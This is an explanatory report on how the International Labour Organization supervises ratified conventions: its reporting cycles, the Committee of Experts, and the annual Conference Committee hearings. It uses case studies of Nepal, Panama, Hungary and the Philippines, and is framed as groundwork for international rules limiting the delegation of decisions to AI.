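# How the International Labour Organization supervises ratified conventions, what compliance it has won, and what that implies for limits on delegating decisions to AI

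## What the ILO is and what a state takes on when it ratifies

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work, with 187 member states and headquarters in Geneva. It writes treaties on matters such as forced labour, trade-union rights and workplace safety, and checks whether the states that ratify them comply. It has almost no power to punish a state that violates a treaty it has ratified, so it has to win compliance by other means. An international rule that reserved certain decisions for humans rather than AI systems would probably begin in much the same way, with states reporting on themselves and a weak body examining the reports.

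Governments set up the ILO in 1919 as part of the Treaty of Versailles. It began with 45 members, according to *International Labour Organization (ILO)*, from the reference publisher EBSCO. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly approved the agreement that recognizes it as a specialized UN agency. The preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021) gives the founders' reasons. One was peace, because they thought miserable working conditions bred unrest. Another was competition, since a country that keeps its labour cheap and harsh makes it harder for others to improve theirs. The competition argument largely explains why the ILO supervises at all, because a government that accepts the cost of better conditions wants some assurance that its rivals have accepted it too.

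### Who votes

Each member state sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, the yearly assembly that adopts the treaties. Two represent the government, one the country's employers and one its workers. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organizations of employers and workers. The Conference can refuse, by two thirds of the votes cast, to admit a delegate it thinks a government chose improperly. If a government sends an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer delegate may sit and speak but not vote.

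The ILO calls this arrangement tripartite. Governments hold half the votes and employers and workers a quarter each, so EBSCO's description of the three groups as equally represented is not quite right for votes. A treaty needs two thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments need support from at least one other group to pass a treaty, and employers and workers together need support from governments.

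A Governing Body of 56 members runs the organization between Conferences, with 28 from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance". The Governing Body sets the Conference's agenda, appoints the Director-General and makes many of the supervisory decisions. The third organ, the International Labour Office, is the secretariat. It had 3,454 staff in December 2025, 1,175 of them in Geneva, according to a news-agency report in the Hindustan Times, *UN agency blocks Trump official's appointment over US arrears*. The staff prepare documents for the other two organs and, on request, help governments draft labour laws or improve their inspection services.

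### From a vote to an obligation

The ILO calls its treaties Conventions. The International Court of Justice, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), counted 192 Conventions in May 2026, six protocols (additions to existing Conventions) and 209 non-binding Recommendations. The Conference adopted the 193rd Convention the following month.

The Conference adopted Convention No. 190, on violence and harassment at work, in June 2019 by 439 votes to 7 with 30 abstentions, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2019) reported. The vote did not bind any state to apply the Convention. But every member government, even if its delegates voted no, must put a new Convention before the authority that can legislate on it, normally the parliament, within a year, or 18 months at most, and tell the ILO the outcome. If that authority refuses its consent, the government's only further duty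 is to report, when the Governing Body asks, on its law and practice in the field and on the obstacles to ratification.

Most Conventions need only two ratifications to enter into force. Uruguay ratified No. 190 on 12 June 2020 and Fiji later the same month (Modern Diplomacy, *ILO Violence and Harassment Convention will enter into force in June 2021*, 2020). The Convention entered into force for those two states on 25 June 2021, 12 months after the second ratification, and it takes effect for every other state 12 months after that state ratifies. Sri Lanka became the 55th state to ratify on 16 April 2026 (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Sri Lanka ratifies the ILO Convention on Violence and Harassment Convention, 2019*, 2026), so the Convention will bind it from April 2027. Sri Lanka ratified nearly seven years after a large majority voted for the Convention, and fewer than a third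 of the ILO's members had ratified it at that point.

The same gap may well open for No. 193, on work that people get through digital platforms, such as taxi driving, food delivery and online data tasks. The Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), the government delegates of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, those of the United Kingdom and India abstained, and the United States is unlikely to ratify. In states that ratify No. 193, platforms will have to disclose automated decision-making and provide for review by a human.

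Employers have complained since 1928 that two ratifications are too few to bring a Convention into force, because the first states to ratify bear the cost while their competitors stay out. In a paper for the Governing Body, the ILO (2003) calculated how a higher threshold would have affected 26 instruments that the Conference had adopted over the previous 20 years and that had since come into force. Requiring six ratifications would have delayed them by a little over two years on average and left four still not in force. A threshold of 12 would have kept 14 of the 26 out of force. The Office's staff also suggested, without giving evidence, that an early start lets the supervisory bodies examine how a Convention works in real cases, which could encourage hesitant states to ratify.

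A state that ratifies a Convention must accept all of it, except where the text itself allows a choice. In its handbook of procedures, the ILO (2019) rules out reservations, the statements by which states exempt themselves from particular clauses of many other treaties. This fits how Conventions are adopted, since a reservation would let a government unilaterally narrow a text that employers and workers had also voted on. Some Conventions do allow choices. For example, a state ratifying No. 102, on social security, must accept at least three of its nine branches of benefit and can leave out the others. A government that wants an optional exemption must declare it when it ratifies or lose it.

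The obligation covers practice as well as law. Some constitutions turn a ratified treaty into domestic law automatically, but according to the handbook, the government must still remove conflicting laws, set penalties where needed, and make sure that inspectors, courts, employers and workers know about the change.

### Getting out

A state can also leave a Convention, a step called denunciation, but only at set times. Under the standard clause, no state may denounce a Convention during the first ten years after it comes into force. A one-year window then opens, and a state that lets it pass must wait another ten years for the next. A denunciation takes effect a year after the ILO registers it. The ten years run from the Convention's first entry into force, not from each state's ratification, so the first window for No. 190 opens in June 2031 for both Uruguay and Sri Lanka. A state that ratifies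 shortly before a window opens can therefore leave soon afterwards, as the ILO acknowledged in its 2003 paper.

Few states have denounced a Convention. Between the first denunciation in 1938 and the end of 2002, the ILO counted 116, excluding the automatic ones that occur when a state ratifies a newer version of the same Convention. Twenty-one of the 116 were of the 1948 Convention on night work by women. In the 1990s employers argued that the long lock-in discouraged states from ratifying, and workers replied that there were too few denunciations to justify making them easier. The figures don't settle this because they leave out any state that never ratified for fear of the lock-in.

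Leaving the ILO itself takes two years' notice and does not release a state early from the Conventions it has ratified.

### The fundamental Conventions

Ten Conventions are classed as fundamental. In 1998 the Conference adopted a Declaration that commits all members to certain basic principles, whether or not they have ratified the Conventions, and the Governing Body identified eight Conventions as fundamental. On 10 June 2022 the Conference added health and safety to the principles, and two more Conventions joined the list. This was the first extension since 1998, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts health & safety as a Fundamental Principle and Right* (2022).

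| Subject | Fundamental Conventions |
|---|---|
| Forced labour | No. 29 (1930, with a Protocol of 2014), No. 105 (1957) |
| Union rights and collective bargaining | No. 87 (1948), No. 98 (1949) |
| Discrimination | No. 100 (1951), No. 111 (1958) |
| Child labour | No. 138 (1973), No. 182 (1999) |
| Safety and health | No. 155 (1981), No. 187 (2006) |

Most of the ILO's best-known disputes concern three of these conventions. No. 29 requires a state to suppress forced or compulsory labour, with exceptions such as military service, work required after a court conviction, emergencies and minor communal tasks. No. 87 gives workers and employers the right to form and join organizations of their choice, and those organizations the right to elect their leaders and run their own activities. National law determines how far these rights extend to the army and police. No. 98 protects workers against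 reprisals for joining a union and commits the state to promoting voluntary collective bargaining.

States have rarely denounced the fundamental Conventions. By the end of 2002, they had denounced only one of the eight then on the list, No. 105, once in 1979 and once in 1990.

### The supervisory ladder

Supervision of ratified Conventions runs from routine paperwork up to a last resort.

1. A government reports on the Conventions it has ratified, every three years for the fundamental ones and the few that concern governance, and every six for the rest, according to ITCILO, the ILO's training centre.
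2. The Committee of Experts, 20 independent jurists, reads these reports together with comments from unions and employers, and it either publishes a criticism, called an observation, or sends the government a less public question, called a direct request.
3. Each June a committee of the Conference, made up of government, employer and worker delegates, picks some of the observations and questions the governments concerned in public.
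4. Under Article 24 of the ILO Constitution a union or employers' association can file a representation, a claim that a state is breaking a Convention it has ratified, and the Governing Body can publish the claim if the government's answer does not satisfy it.
5. The Committee on Freedom of Association, with six members each from the government, employer and worker groups of the Governing Body, hears complaints about union rights, even against states that never ratified Nos 87 and 98.
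6. Under Article 26 another state that has ratified the same Convention, a Conference delegate or the Governing Body itself can start a formal complaint.
7. The Governing Body may then appoint a Commission of Inquiry, which establishes the facts and makes recommendations that the government must, within three months, accept or decline, with the option of taking the case to the International Court of Justice.
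8. If the government does not carry the recommendations out, Article 33 lets the Governing Body propose measures to the Conference.

A complainant can skip the lower steps, because Article 26 requires neither an earlier representation nor a public session in June. In practice, though, the Governing Body uses the higher steps sparingly. ITCILO describes Commissions of Inquiry as generally a response to persistent and serious violations by a state that has repeatedly refused to address them.

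The ILO Constitution provides for no fines, no power to order trade sanctions, and no inspectors with a right to enter a country or workplace. Members promise to give a Commission of Inquiry the information they hold, but the Commission cannot enter a country without its government's consent. A member two full years behind on its dues loses its vote unless the Conference excuses it, which is the closest thing to an automatic penalty, but no such rule applies to a member that jails union leaders. *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders*, a news report on No. 193 in The Nation (Thailand), mentions two substitutes for direct enforcement. States can file complaints that build up pressure, and workers may be able to sue in their country's courts once it has written a Convention into its own law. Lawsuits can be much stronger than complaints, but they depend on courts that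 will rule against powerful defendants.

### Judging a claimed success

When a government changes course after ILO criticism, the ILO has not forced it to. The criticism may have embarrassed the government or strengthened people inside the country who already wanted the change. ILO advice and money may have made the change affordable. Or the government may have been about to make the change anyway. Four questions help distinguish these explanations.

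Changes in law are usually the easiest to establish, because statutes and decrees are public and dated. They are also the easiest for a government to make, since it can amend a labour code and go on as before. It therefore matters more what changed in practice and who measured it. A ministry's figures on its own conduct deserve less trust than a survey by people the ministry neither pays nor can arrest, and a union's count may be biased the other way. If nobody measured anything before the reform, any estimate of its effect is partly guesswork.

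States that attract the ILO's harshest criticism often face foreign sanctions, boycotts by buyers, the loss of trade preferences or strikes at home in the same years, so it can be hard to tell which pressure led to a reform. Dates help but rarely settle the question. For example, if a reform comes two years after a Commission of Inquiry reports and two weeks after a large customer threatens to stop buying, the threat looks like the more immediate cause, but the customer may have acted on the Commission's findings.

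It is too early to know whether a reform that is two or three years old will last. A new government or a coup can quickly undo changes that took a decade to negotiate, and a government that wanted only to end a complaint may lose interest once the case closes.

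## Regular reports and the Committee of Experts

Article 22 of the ILO Constitution requires governments to report on the Conventions they have ratified, and routine supervision is based on these reports. The Committee of Experts works almost entirely from documents, checking the reports against the Convention, the country's laws and anything that unions and employers submit.

### From a report to a comment

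The Governing Body lengthened the reporting interval for fundamental and governance Conventions from two years to the current three in 2009, and for most others from five years to the current six in 2018, according to the ILO's *تقرير لجنة الخبراء بشأن تطبيق الاتفاقيات والتوصيات* (2026), the Arabic text of the Committee's latest general report. The governance Conventions are those on labour inspection, employment policy and tripartite consultation.

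The first report after ratification has to be detailed. Later ones are usually simplified. In these, the government describes new laws and other measures, answers the Committee's earlier comments, and gives some information about practice, such as statistics, inspection results and court decisions. Reports are due between 1 June and 1 September.

Article 23 requires the government to send copies of its reports to the country's representative employers' and workers' organizations. These organizations can comment through the government or directly to the Office, which forwards direct comments so that the government can reply. The Committee received 856 comments on ratified Conventions for its December 2025 session, 622 of them directly. These comments are often the only information in the file that the government did not select.

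The Committee normally defers a comment that arrives after 1 September in a reporting year unless the government has replied to it. It makes exceptions for well-supported allegations that concern life and death or basic human rights, or where delay would do irreparable harm. In years when no report is due, it waits until the next report to consider comments that repeat old points.

Each member of the Committee takes initial responsibility for a group of Conventions, studies the reports on them and drafts conclusions. The full Committee then discusses the drafts and decides by consensus. In December 2025 it found nothing to add in 228 cases, and in the others it wrote 1,025 direct requests and 613 observations.

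An observation usually concerns a serious or long-standing breach. The Committee prints it in its annual report, which goes to the Conference the following June. A direct request typically deals with technical points or asks for facts the Committee needs to reach a judgment. The Committee also uses direct requests to respond to first reports. It sends them to governments and leaves them out of the printed report, but anyone can read them in the ILO's online database.

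Employers doubt that the distinction is useful or clear. In June 2025 their representatives on the Conference Committee proposed abolishing direct requests and having the Office's staff ask for clarification instead. The workers' representatives defended direct requests as a legitimate part of the dialogue with governments. The change would probably matter, because a government can more easily ignore a query from an official than one from a committee of jurists.

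The Committee can also ask for a report ahead of schedule or, in the most serious cases, ask a government to supply full particulars to the next Conference. It made the second request three times in December 2025, to Eritrea over forced labour, Mali over the worst forms of child labour and Russia over Convention No. 87. In deciding, it considers how serious and urgent the problem is, how long it has lasted and how well the government has responded.

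### Who the Experts are

In the ILO's first years, the full Conference examined governments' reports. As ratifications multiplied, it could no longer both examine the reports and write new Conventions. In 1926 it set up a committee of its own delegates, now the Conference Committee, and asked the Governing Body to appoint a technical committee, now the Committee of Experts.

The Director-General proposes the Committee's members, the Governing Body's officers make a recommendation, and the Governing Body appoints them. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable three-year terms, and since 2002 the Committee has capped their total service at 15 years. The current 20 members come from 20 different countries and include a former president of Colombia's supreme court, the president of Nigeria's national labour court, law professors and practising advocates.

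Some members have also held high government office. Of the four who joined in 2025, Athaliah Molokomme was Botswana's attorney general and, until 2024, its ambassador in Geneva, and Rosalinda Vélez Juárez was Mexico's labour minister. Such people know how a ministry works, but they may also accept a ministry's excuses more readily than a union lawyer would. In a statement for the Committee's centenary, the members committed to representing no particular interest and avoiding actual, potential or perceived conflicts of interest.

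The Committee's opinions do not bind states. The Committee maintains that it has to determine what a Convention means to judge whether a state applies it. Employers have disputed this, most sharply over the right to strike.

### "With satisfaction" and "with interest"

Since 1964 the Committee has listed the cases in which it notes a change "with satisfaction". It uses the phrase when, after its comments on a particular point, a government has passed or amended a law or significantly changed its policy or practice, and the Committee considers that point settled. In 1979 it separated out a weaker category, noted "with interest", for measures advanced enough to justify expecting further progress, such as a bill before parliament, consultations with unions and employers, a new policy or a court ruling.

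At its December 2025 session the Committee expressed satisfaction in 25 cases across 24 countries and interest in 199 cases across 114 countries. According to the ILO, this brought the total for satisfaction since 1964 to 3,288. The average is about 52 a year, more than twice the latest figure. Governments may be reforming less, or the Committee may have become stricter. Some cases that would once have counted as satisfaction may now be recorded as interest, and longer reporting intervals mean fewer reports in which to find progress. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

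The count shows that governments have, thousands of times, changed something the Committee had criticized. Each entry names a country and a Convention, so readers can look it up. But the Committee requires only that the change came after its comments, so the comments may not have caused it. Statistical studies that compare states address causation more directly, but they have their own problems.

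The Committee warns that its satisfaction on one point doesn't mean the country complies with the Convention as a whole. Ecuador's record on Convention No. 98, on collective bargaining, shows that a favourable mention can mean little. At its December 2025 session the Committee noted a measure there with interest, but it also asked Ecuador for a full reply on No. 98 outside the normal cycle, followed up criticism from the Conference Committee, and named Ecuador among the countries where technical assistance would be especially useful in applying that Convention.

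The figures have other weaknesses as evidence of change in workplaces. The Committee may express satisfaction when a law passes and examine its enforcement later. The total is cumulative, so a repeal does not reduce it. A success rate would also require a matching count of all the points the Committee has raised since 1964, and there is none. Cases of interest can include activities under the ILO's own technical cooperation projects, so the Committee can record a training programme run by the ILO as progress.

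### General Surveys

The Committee uses the reports that Article 19 requires on unratified Conventions to write a General Survey. The Governing Body picks the survey's subject and the group of Conventions and Recommendations it examines. The survey covers both ratifying and non-ratifying states. The 2026 survey concerns employment and decent work for peace and resilience.

When a state has not ratified a Convention, a survey can describe how far its law already matches the Convention and what stands in the way of ratification, but can't find the state in breach. The description depends on the government answering, and seventeen members, including Fiji, Romania and San Marino, have sent none of the Article 19 reports on unratified Conventions and on Recommendations that the Office requested over the past five years.

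The Committee also checks whether states meet their separate duty under Article 19 to submit new instruments to their national parliaments. In December 2025 it named 22 states, including Hungary, that had failed to do so over at least seven Conference sessions that adopted new instruments, down from 48 in 2020. When a government sends no information on the matter, the Committee uses progressively stronger wording. It first notes the silence, then notes it with regret, after three consecutive years with deep regret, and after four with concern and later deep concern. The Conference Committee can ask the states with the most serious failures to explain themselves, but there is no further penalty.

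### Missing reports and unverified ones

The Committee's latest figures, which the ILO published in 2026, show governments sending their reports more punctually but hardly any more of them.

| | 2024 session | 2025 session |
|---|---|---|
| Reports requested | 1,909 | 1,913 |
| Received by 1 September | 809 (42.4%) | 1,050 (54.9%) |
| Received by the end of the session | 1,405 (73.6%) | 1,417 (74.1%) |
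| First reports received | 43 of 81 | 55 of 87 |
| Comments from workers' organizations | 607 | 744 |
| Comments from employers' organizations | 179 | 154 |

Governments did not send 496 reports in 2025, about a quarter of those requested. If a report comes late, the Committee may postpone it to a later session, and the unions that commented on it also have to wait.

Some governments send a report but don't answer the Committee's questions. In December 2025 the Committee listed 37 governments that had replied to few or none of its pending comments, two of them only for an overseas territory. The list includes the United States, Canada, Singapore and the Czech Republic as well as Haiti and Yemen, so a shortage of officials can't be the whole explanation. Failing to reply usually triggers an automatic request for another report.

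Lack of capacity does matter in some countries. With the Office's help, Syria cleared a decade's backlog by sending more than 40 reports in a single year. Specialists from the ILO and its training centre helped more than 45 countries with their reports. Vanuatu, by contrast, has owed its first report on No. 138, the minimum age Convention, since 2021. The Committee has warned Vanuatu and six other governments that it may examine their application of a Convention without a first report, using whatever information is available. Before the Committee began this practice in 2017, a government could postpone examination by not sending its first report.

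The workload is heavy for 20 people, many of whom are sitting judges, professors or practising lawyers. An even split would give each member about 70 reports to read and 80 comments to write. The Committee also has nearly 900 submissions from unions and employers to consider. Members study the files beforehand, but their joint session to settle everything lasted only from 1 to 13 December. The Office's staff presumably do much of the preparation, and the Committee thanks them for making a complicated task possible.

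Committee members don't visit factories or question witnesses. Governments have asked for more frequent exchanges with the Committee, and in December 2025 it repeated that it couldn't deal directly with individual governments on particular cases without risking its independence. That is reasonable for a body of judges, but it leaves the Committee dependent on what others send. It can check laws fairly easily from Geneva. To check practice, it relies on the ministry's statistics and on unions or employers who contradict them. If a country has crushed its independent unions, there may be nobody at home who dares to contradict the ministry, so its record on paper can look better than that of a country with better conditions.

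### The change to thematic reports

The ILO has been trying to simplify reporting since 2013. It piloted thematic reports from 2019 to 2023, and in November 2024 the Governing Body agreed to explore extending the approach to all Conventions, according to the ILO's *Normative Webinar Info Note* (2025). The Governing Body approved the extension in November 2025. A government will send one report for each of 15 subjects, such as forced labour, wages or migrant workers, instead of a separate report on each Convention. It will fill in only the parts that concern Conventions it has ratified.

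The ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: to lighten the process without weakening supervision, and to let states learn from each other by making it easier to find information on laws that comply with the Conventions. The Experts have welcomed the change because they will be able to write one consolidated comment on a subject, and several governments had asked them for shorter, more practical comments.

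The new system starts in 2027, and its timetable runs to 2034. The intervals of three and six years remain, except that labour inspection and labour administration move to their own four-year cycle, so states will report less often on the governance Conventions on inspection. In the ILO's example schedule for an imaginary state that has ratified widely, the state submits two to five reports a year, 25 over the eight years.

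Governments owe no regular reports in 2026, to allow for the change. They owe only first reports and those that the Committee of Experts, the Conference Committee or the Governing Body has specifically requested. The Committee of Experts has also suspended for 2026 its practice of examining states that have not submitted a report, except where a first report is missing.

Fewer reports won't necessarily mean less work, because the new forms still cover every substantive provision of each Convention. Missing a deadline may also matter more. A government that fails to send its report on equality, for instance, will leave the Committee with nothing on any of the equality Conventions, whereas before it might have sent reports on some of them. But the ILO is building an online application that will keep a government's earlier answers, so officials won't have to start from a blank form. Other governments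 will be able to read a report once the Experts have examined it, unless the government that submitted it marks it restricted. Governments that met the Experts in December 2025 stressed the importance of publishing the reports openly.

### Nepal and Convention No. 98

Nepal's reports on No. 98 show how slow the reporting cycle is, even for a fundamental Convention. The Conference Committee questioned Nepal about No. 98 in June 2025. In December the Experts followed up its conclusions and listed Nepal among the countries where technical assistance would be especially useful in closing gaps in law and practice. Their published report includes observations on Nepal's application of No. 98 and other Conventions, which Diplomat Nepal's *ILO calls for continued alignment of Nepal’s labour laws with international standards* (2026) presented as a call to keep bringing the country's law into line.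 Under the new timetable, Nepal's next three regular reports are due in 2027, 2030 and 2033.

Suppose employers in Nepal began dismissing union organizers in January 2028 and labour inspectors did nothing. If present deadlines hold, the government would report in the summer of 2030, the Experts would examine the report that December, and the Conference would see their comment in June 2031, almost three and a half years after the first dismissals. If a union wrote to the Office before 1 September 2028 and the Committee accepted the case as exceptional, the comment could reach the Conference in June 2029. If the Committee did not accept it as exceptional, the government's first regular answer to the Experts' comment would come in 2033.

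## Public questioning of governments at the annual Conference

Each June the Committee of Experts' report goes to the Conference Committee (the Committee on the Application of Standards), which meets throughout the Conference. A government that has answered the Experts in writing may then have to answer aloud, in front of other governments and often unionists from its own country. Alfred O'Rahilly, an Irish professor who represented his government in Geneva, suggested such a committee in 1925, according to Joyce's *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026*, written for the Irish Congress of Trade Unions.

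The government, employer and worker groups have equal voting weight in the Committee, whereas governments hold half the votes in the full Conference. Employers and workers can therefore outvote all the governments in the Committee if they agree with each other.

The Committee also considers matters beyond individual countries. The general part of its 2024 report, the ILO's *Informe de la Comisión de Aplicación de Normas*, covers broad questions about labour standards, reports on unratified Conventions, and governments' compliance with their reporting duties.

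### Choosing the cases

About a month before the Conference opens, the employers' and workers' groups circulate a long list of some 40 cases taken from the Experts' observations. This gives the governments on the list time to send written information and prepare a defence. When the session starts, the two groups agree on a short list of about 24 cases, without governments taking part in the choice, and the Committee adopts it.

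According to ITCILO's *ILO action*, the short list normally includes every "double-footnoted" case, meaning one in which the Experts have asked the government for full particulars, as they did with Eritrea, Mali and Russia for June 2026. The two groups bargain over the remaining places. Under published criteria, they should consider how serious and persistent the breach is, how the government responded to the Experts, and whether a discussion is likely to have a tangible effect. They should also balance regions, richer and poorer countries, and different kinds of Convention.

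Neither the employers' group nor the workers' group can add a case without the other's consent, so each gives up some cases it wants. In 2012 they could not agree on a list because of their dispute over the right to strike, so the Committee heard no individual cases.

Panama's recent appearances may show the effect of this bargaining. In June 2025 the Committee questioned Panama about Convention No. 122, on employment policy. Unions were mainly concerned about arrests and raids against SUNTRACS, a construction union. BWI (2025), the international federation of building workers' unions, argued in the hearing that Panama could not really comply with No. 122 without respecting the two union-rights Conventions, Nos 87 and 98. A year later the Committee called Panama back to answer questions about No. 87. The groups bargain in private, so outsiders can't tell whether they chose No. 122 in 2025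 as a compromise or because the Experts had the most to say about it.

### In the room

The government speaks first, followed by the spokespersons of the workers' and employers' groups. Delegates from the country's own unions and employers' organizations speak next, and then anyone else on the Committee who has asked to speak. The government replies at the end. Nobody cross-examines witnesses, and most speakers read prepared statements.

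The pressure comes mainly from the number and variety of speakers. When the Committee heard the Philippines in June 2024, delegates from at least ten countries raised concerns about violations, according to Nagkaisa (2024), a coalition of Philippine unions. Nagkaisa also accused the country's labour department of evading and misrepresenting the issues. Governments often speak in blocs. At the 2026 hearing on the Philippines, the EU gave one statement for its member states, and six other countries aligned themselves with it, according to *ILC114* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

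The June 2025 hearing on Hungary was about more technical complaints. *Landmark protections mark 2025 International Labour Conference* (2025) summarizes what IndustriALL, a federation of industrial unions, told the Committee. IndustriALL said Hungary had abolished the deduction of union dues from wages, and blamed this for a sharp fall in membership and income. It also objected to vague laws and digital surveillance of workers, and asked for simpler union registration, changes to the Strike Act and a return to bargaining by sector. These were a union's claims, but a government can check most of them and rebut any that are wrong.

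Taking part can be risky for people who contradict their government. While the Committee was discussing Panama in June 2026, there was a raid on the headquarters of CONUSI, a Panamanian union confederation whose leaders were participating in the Committee's work. Joyce reports that the workers' group called the raid a direct reprisal. The Committee relies on such people to challenge official accounts but cannot protect them once they return home.

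An hour or two of criticism may matter to a government because of the pressure it can create. *Compliance without coercion*, a political science paper on ILO reporting, suggests that this pressure can come through a country's elites, its domestic politics and campaigners abroad. The paper assumes that leaders care about their reputation, because it affects future dealings with other states, and about their standing among their peers. On this account, the hearing matters most if people outside the room hear about it, so a government that controls its press and faces no organized opposition would have less to fear.

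### Conclusions, missions and special paragraphs

After the hearing, the employers' and workers' spokespersons draft conclusions containing only recommendations that both accept. The Committee then adopts the conclusions, delivers them orally to the government and publishes them with a summary of the debate.

In its conclusions, the Committee usually asks the government to change its law or practice and to provide information that the Experts can examine at their next session. It may also urge the government to accept technical assistance, such as help in drafting a bill or training inspectors. In harder cases, it asks the government to receive a mission, which may consist of ILO officials or, in a high-level tripartite mission, senior government, employer and worker representatives. A mission can meet ministers, unionists and employers and hear things that no one put in writing, but it needs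 the government's consent. The Experts review the government's response in December, and if it does not satisfy the employer and worker groups, the case may return to the Committee the following June.

In the worst cases, the Committee puts its conclusions in a special paragraph of its report to draw the whole Conference's attention to them, as it did for Belarus and Myanmar in June 2022. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), the largest global union body, called this the Committee's highest sanction in a statement that Scoop published as *Key Outcomes Of ILO Conference*. A special paragraph marks a government as one that ordinary discussion has failed to persuade, which makes harsher procedures easier to justify later. It does not itself take away a government's vote, money or trade.

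The Committee has traditionally adopted conclusions by consensus, but a few governments have begun to resist. In its closing statement of 11 June 2026, published by EEAS, the EU regretted that two governments had insisted on a vote on their own conclusions, one of them for the third time. The passage names neither government and is in square brackets, which may be left over from drafting. A government has little chance of winning such a vote, since the employers and workers who wrote the text hold two thirds of the voting weight. But a vote lets the government tell its public that the conclusions were contested, and it makes other governments take sides. The EU also regretted that one government had not made itself available when the Committee planned to hear the double-footnoted cases.

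### The cases of June 2025 and June 2026

The Committee examined 24 individual cases in 2025 and held a special sitting on Belarus. In 2026 it examined 23 and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar (Turkish Ministry of Labour and Social Security, *Within the framework of the 114th International Labour Conference*, 2026). The cases below show the range.

| Session | Country | Convention |
|---|---|---|
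| 2025 | Georgia | No. 87, freedom of association |
| 2025 | Hungary | No. 87, freedom of association |
| 2025 | Malaysia | No. 98, collective bargaining |
| 2025 | Nepal | No. 98, collective bargaining |
| 2025 | Panama | No. 122, employment policy |
| 2025 | Kyrgyzstan | No. 81, labour inspection |
| 2025 | Ghana | No. 103, maternity protection |
| 2026 | Panama | No. 87, freedom of association |
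| 2026 | Philippines | No. 98, collective bargaining |

IndustriALL also spoke on Iraq in 2025. BWI intervened in most of the 2025 cases in the table, so the table probably overstates the share that concerned union rights.

The 2026 conclusions on the Philippines dealt with union-busting, blacklisting, and the dismissal and suspension of workers for union activity. They called for collective agreements to cover more workers and included proposals on public employees, the electricity sector and workplaces without a union. This account comes from *ILO landmark recommendations to PH govt should be implemented* (2026) by CTUHR, a Philippine labour-rights organization. CTUHR welcomed the conclusions but objected that they did not mention killings and detentions of labour activists, or the labour secretary's power to halt strikes.

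This is partly because the Committee examines one Convention at a time, and No. 98 does not cover civil liberties in general. The drafting procedure probably matters too. Employers must agree to the text, and they do not accept that the Conventions on union rights protect strikes, so the text is unlikely to defend strikes.

The Committee's earlier conclusions on Convention No. 87 used broader language. They told the government to "put an immediate end to any violation of freedom of association", according to Kilusang Mayo Uno, a militant Philippine union federation. The 2026 wording is narrower but easier to check, because an outsider can count how many workers a collective agreement covers.

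### Is the selection political?

Governments on the short list often complain that the Committee picks its targets for political reasons. They have a point about the procedure, because two interest groups choose the cases in private and don't publish reasons for preferring one country to another. Only about one in 27 of the Experts' observations from December 2025 became an individual case the following June, so the Committee inevitably leaves out governments whose conduct is as bad as that of some it calls. A country with well-connected unions probably has a better chance of being listed than one whose unions the state has destroyed.

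The Committee can also call governments only over conventions they have ratified. It can't call the United States for breaking Conventions Nos 87 or 98, because the United States has ratified neither. Governments that have ratified many conventions can be questioned about more of them, which must seem unfair to those governments.

The employer and worker groups choose cases from a pool supplied by the independent jurists of the Committee of Experts, so they cannot pick a country the Experts have not criticized. Each group can block the other, which makes it hard for unions to pursue a government merely for being friendly to business, or for employers to pursue one merely for being socialist. Governments do not choose the cases, so rivalries between states have less influence than in bodies where they do.

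The choice of governments gives these replies some support. The Committee questioned China in 2022 and asked it to accept a mission, so large states are not always spared. In 2025 it questioned Hungary, an EU member, although the EU is among the Committee's strongest supporters. Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO* carries an ITUC list of governments questioned in 2023 that includes Costa Rica, a stable democracy. But a few examples can't rule out a bias. A proper test would compare the governments chosen from the long list with those not chosen, after allowing for how serious their breaches were. The charge would hold if powerful states still escaped questioning more often than weak ones.

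The way governments are selected also makes it harder to judge whether the hearings work. One criterion is whether discussion is likely to have a tangible effect, so the groups may choose governments that were already inclined to change. Comparing questioned governments with unquestioned ones would then overstate the hearings' effect, but it would understate the effect if the groups mostly choose the most stubborn governments.

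The procedure is political in that interest groups negotiate it, but there is only weak evidence that it is consistently biased against particular countries. A place on the short list is therefore good evidence that a country has a serious problem, though a country left off the list may have one too.

### The Philippines, called back

The employers' and workers' groups choose the short list of countries to be questioned, and leaving a country off it involves no finding about its conduct. The Committee questioned the Philippines in 2023 and 2024 about Convention No. 87, over long-standing allegations of harassment and violence against union members. When the country was not on the 2025 list, Labour Secretary Bienvenido Laguesma said this reflected the ILO's acknowledgment of its progress, according to the Daily Tribune's *Phl spared from ILO labor probe, cites progress in workers’ rights*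 (2025). In June 2026 the Philippines was back on the list, this time over Convention No. 98, which it had ratified in 1953, according to the news site Radar (2026).

By June 2026 the Philippine government had issued Executive Order 97, which bans "red-tagging" in the labour sector, according to CTUHR's *Intl labor ranking for Philippines still dire*. Red-tagging means publicly labelling someone a communist or an insurgent, which can put the person in danger in the Philippines. The order directly addresses one of the unions' main complaints, but a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress. The labour secretary kept the power to take over a dispute and order strikers back to work.

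CTUHR reports that harassment, surveillance and red-tagging continue, especially in Southern Tagalog and Southern Mindanao, and that the labour secretary has used the power over strikes increasingly often. It counts 109 killings of labour activists since 2016 and 20 political prisoners from the labour movement. CTUHR campaigns on these issues, so its figures need checking, though it is better placed to collect them than anyone in Geneva. The count of killings is a running total, so it doesn't show whether killings became rarer after the hearings.

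Some of the cases that unions cite are old. *KMU SMR says ILO findings echo Southern Mindanao labor struggles* (Davao Today, 2026) reports a regional union official's account of a strike by about 900 workers at the fruit company Sumifru in October 2018, which the labour secretary halted by order. The strike shows how the secretary's power to stop strikes works, but it happened too early to show what changed after 2023. The same official said that drivers who joined transport strikes in Davao in December 2023 and March 2026, after the hearings began, had received warnings about their franchises. This suggests that officials still discourage collective action, although the account comes from one side.

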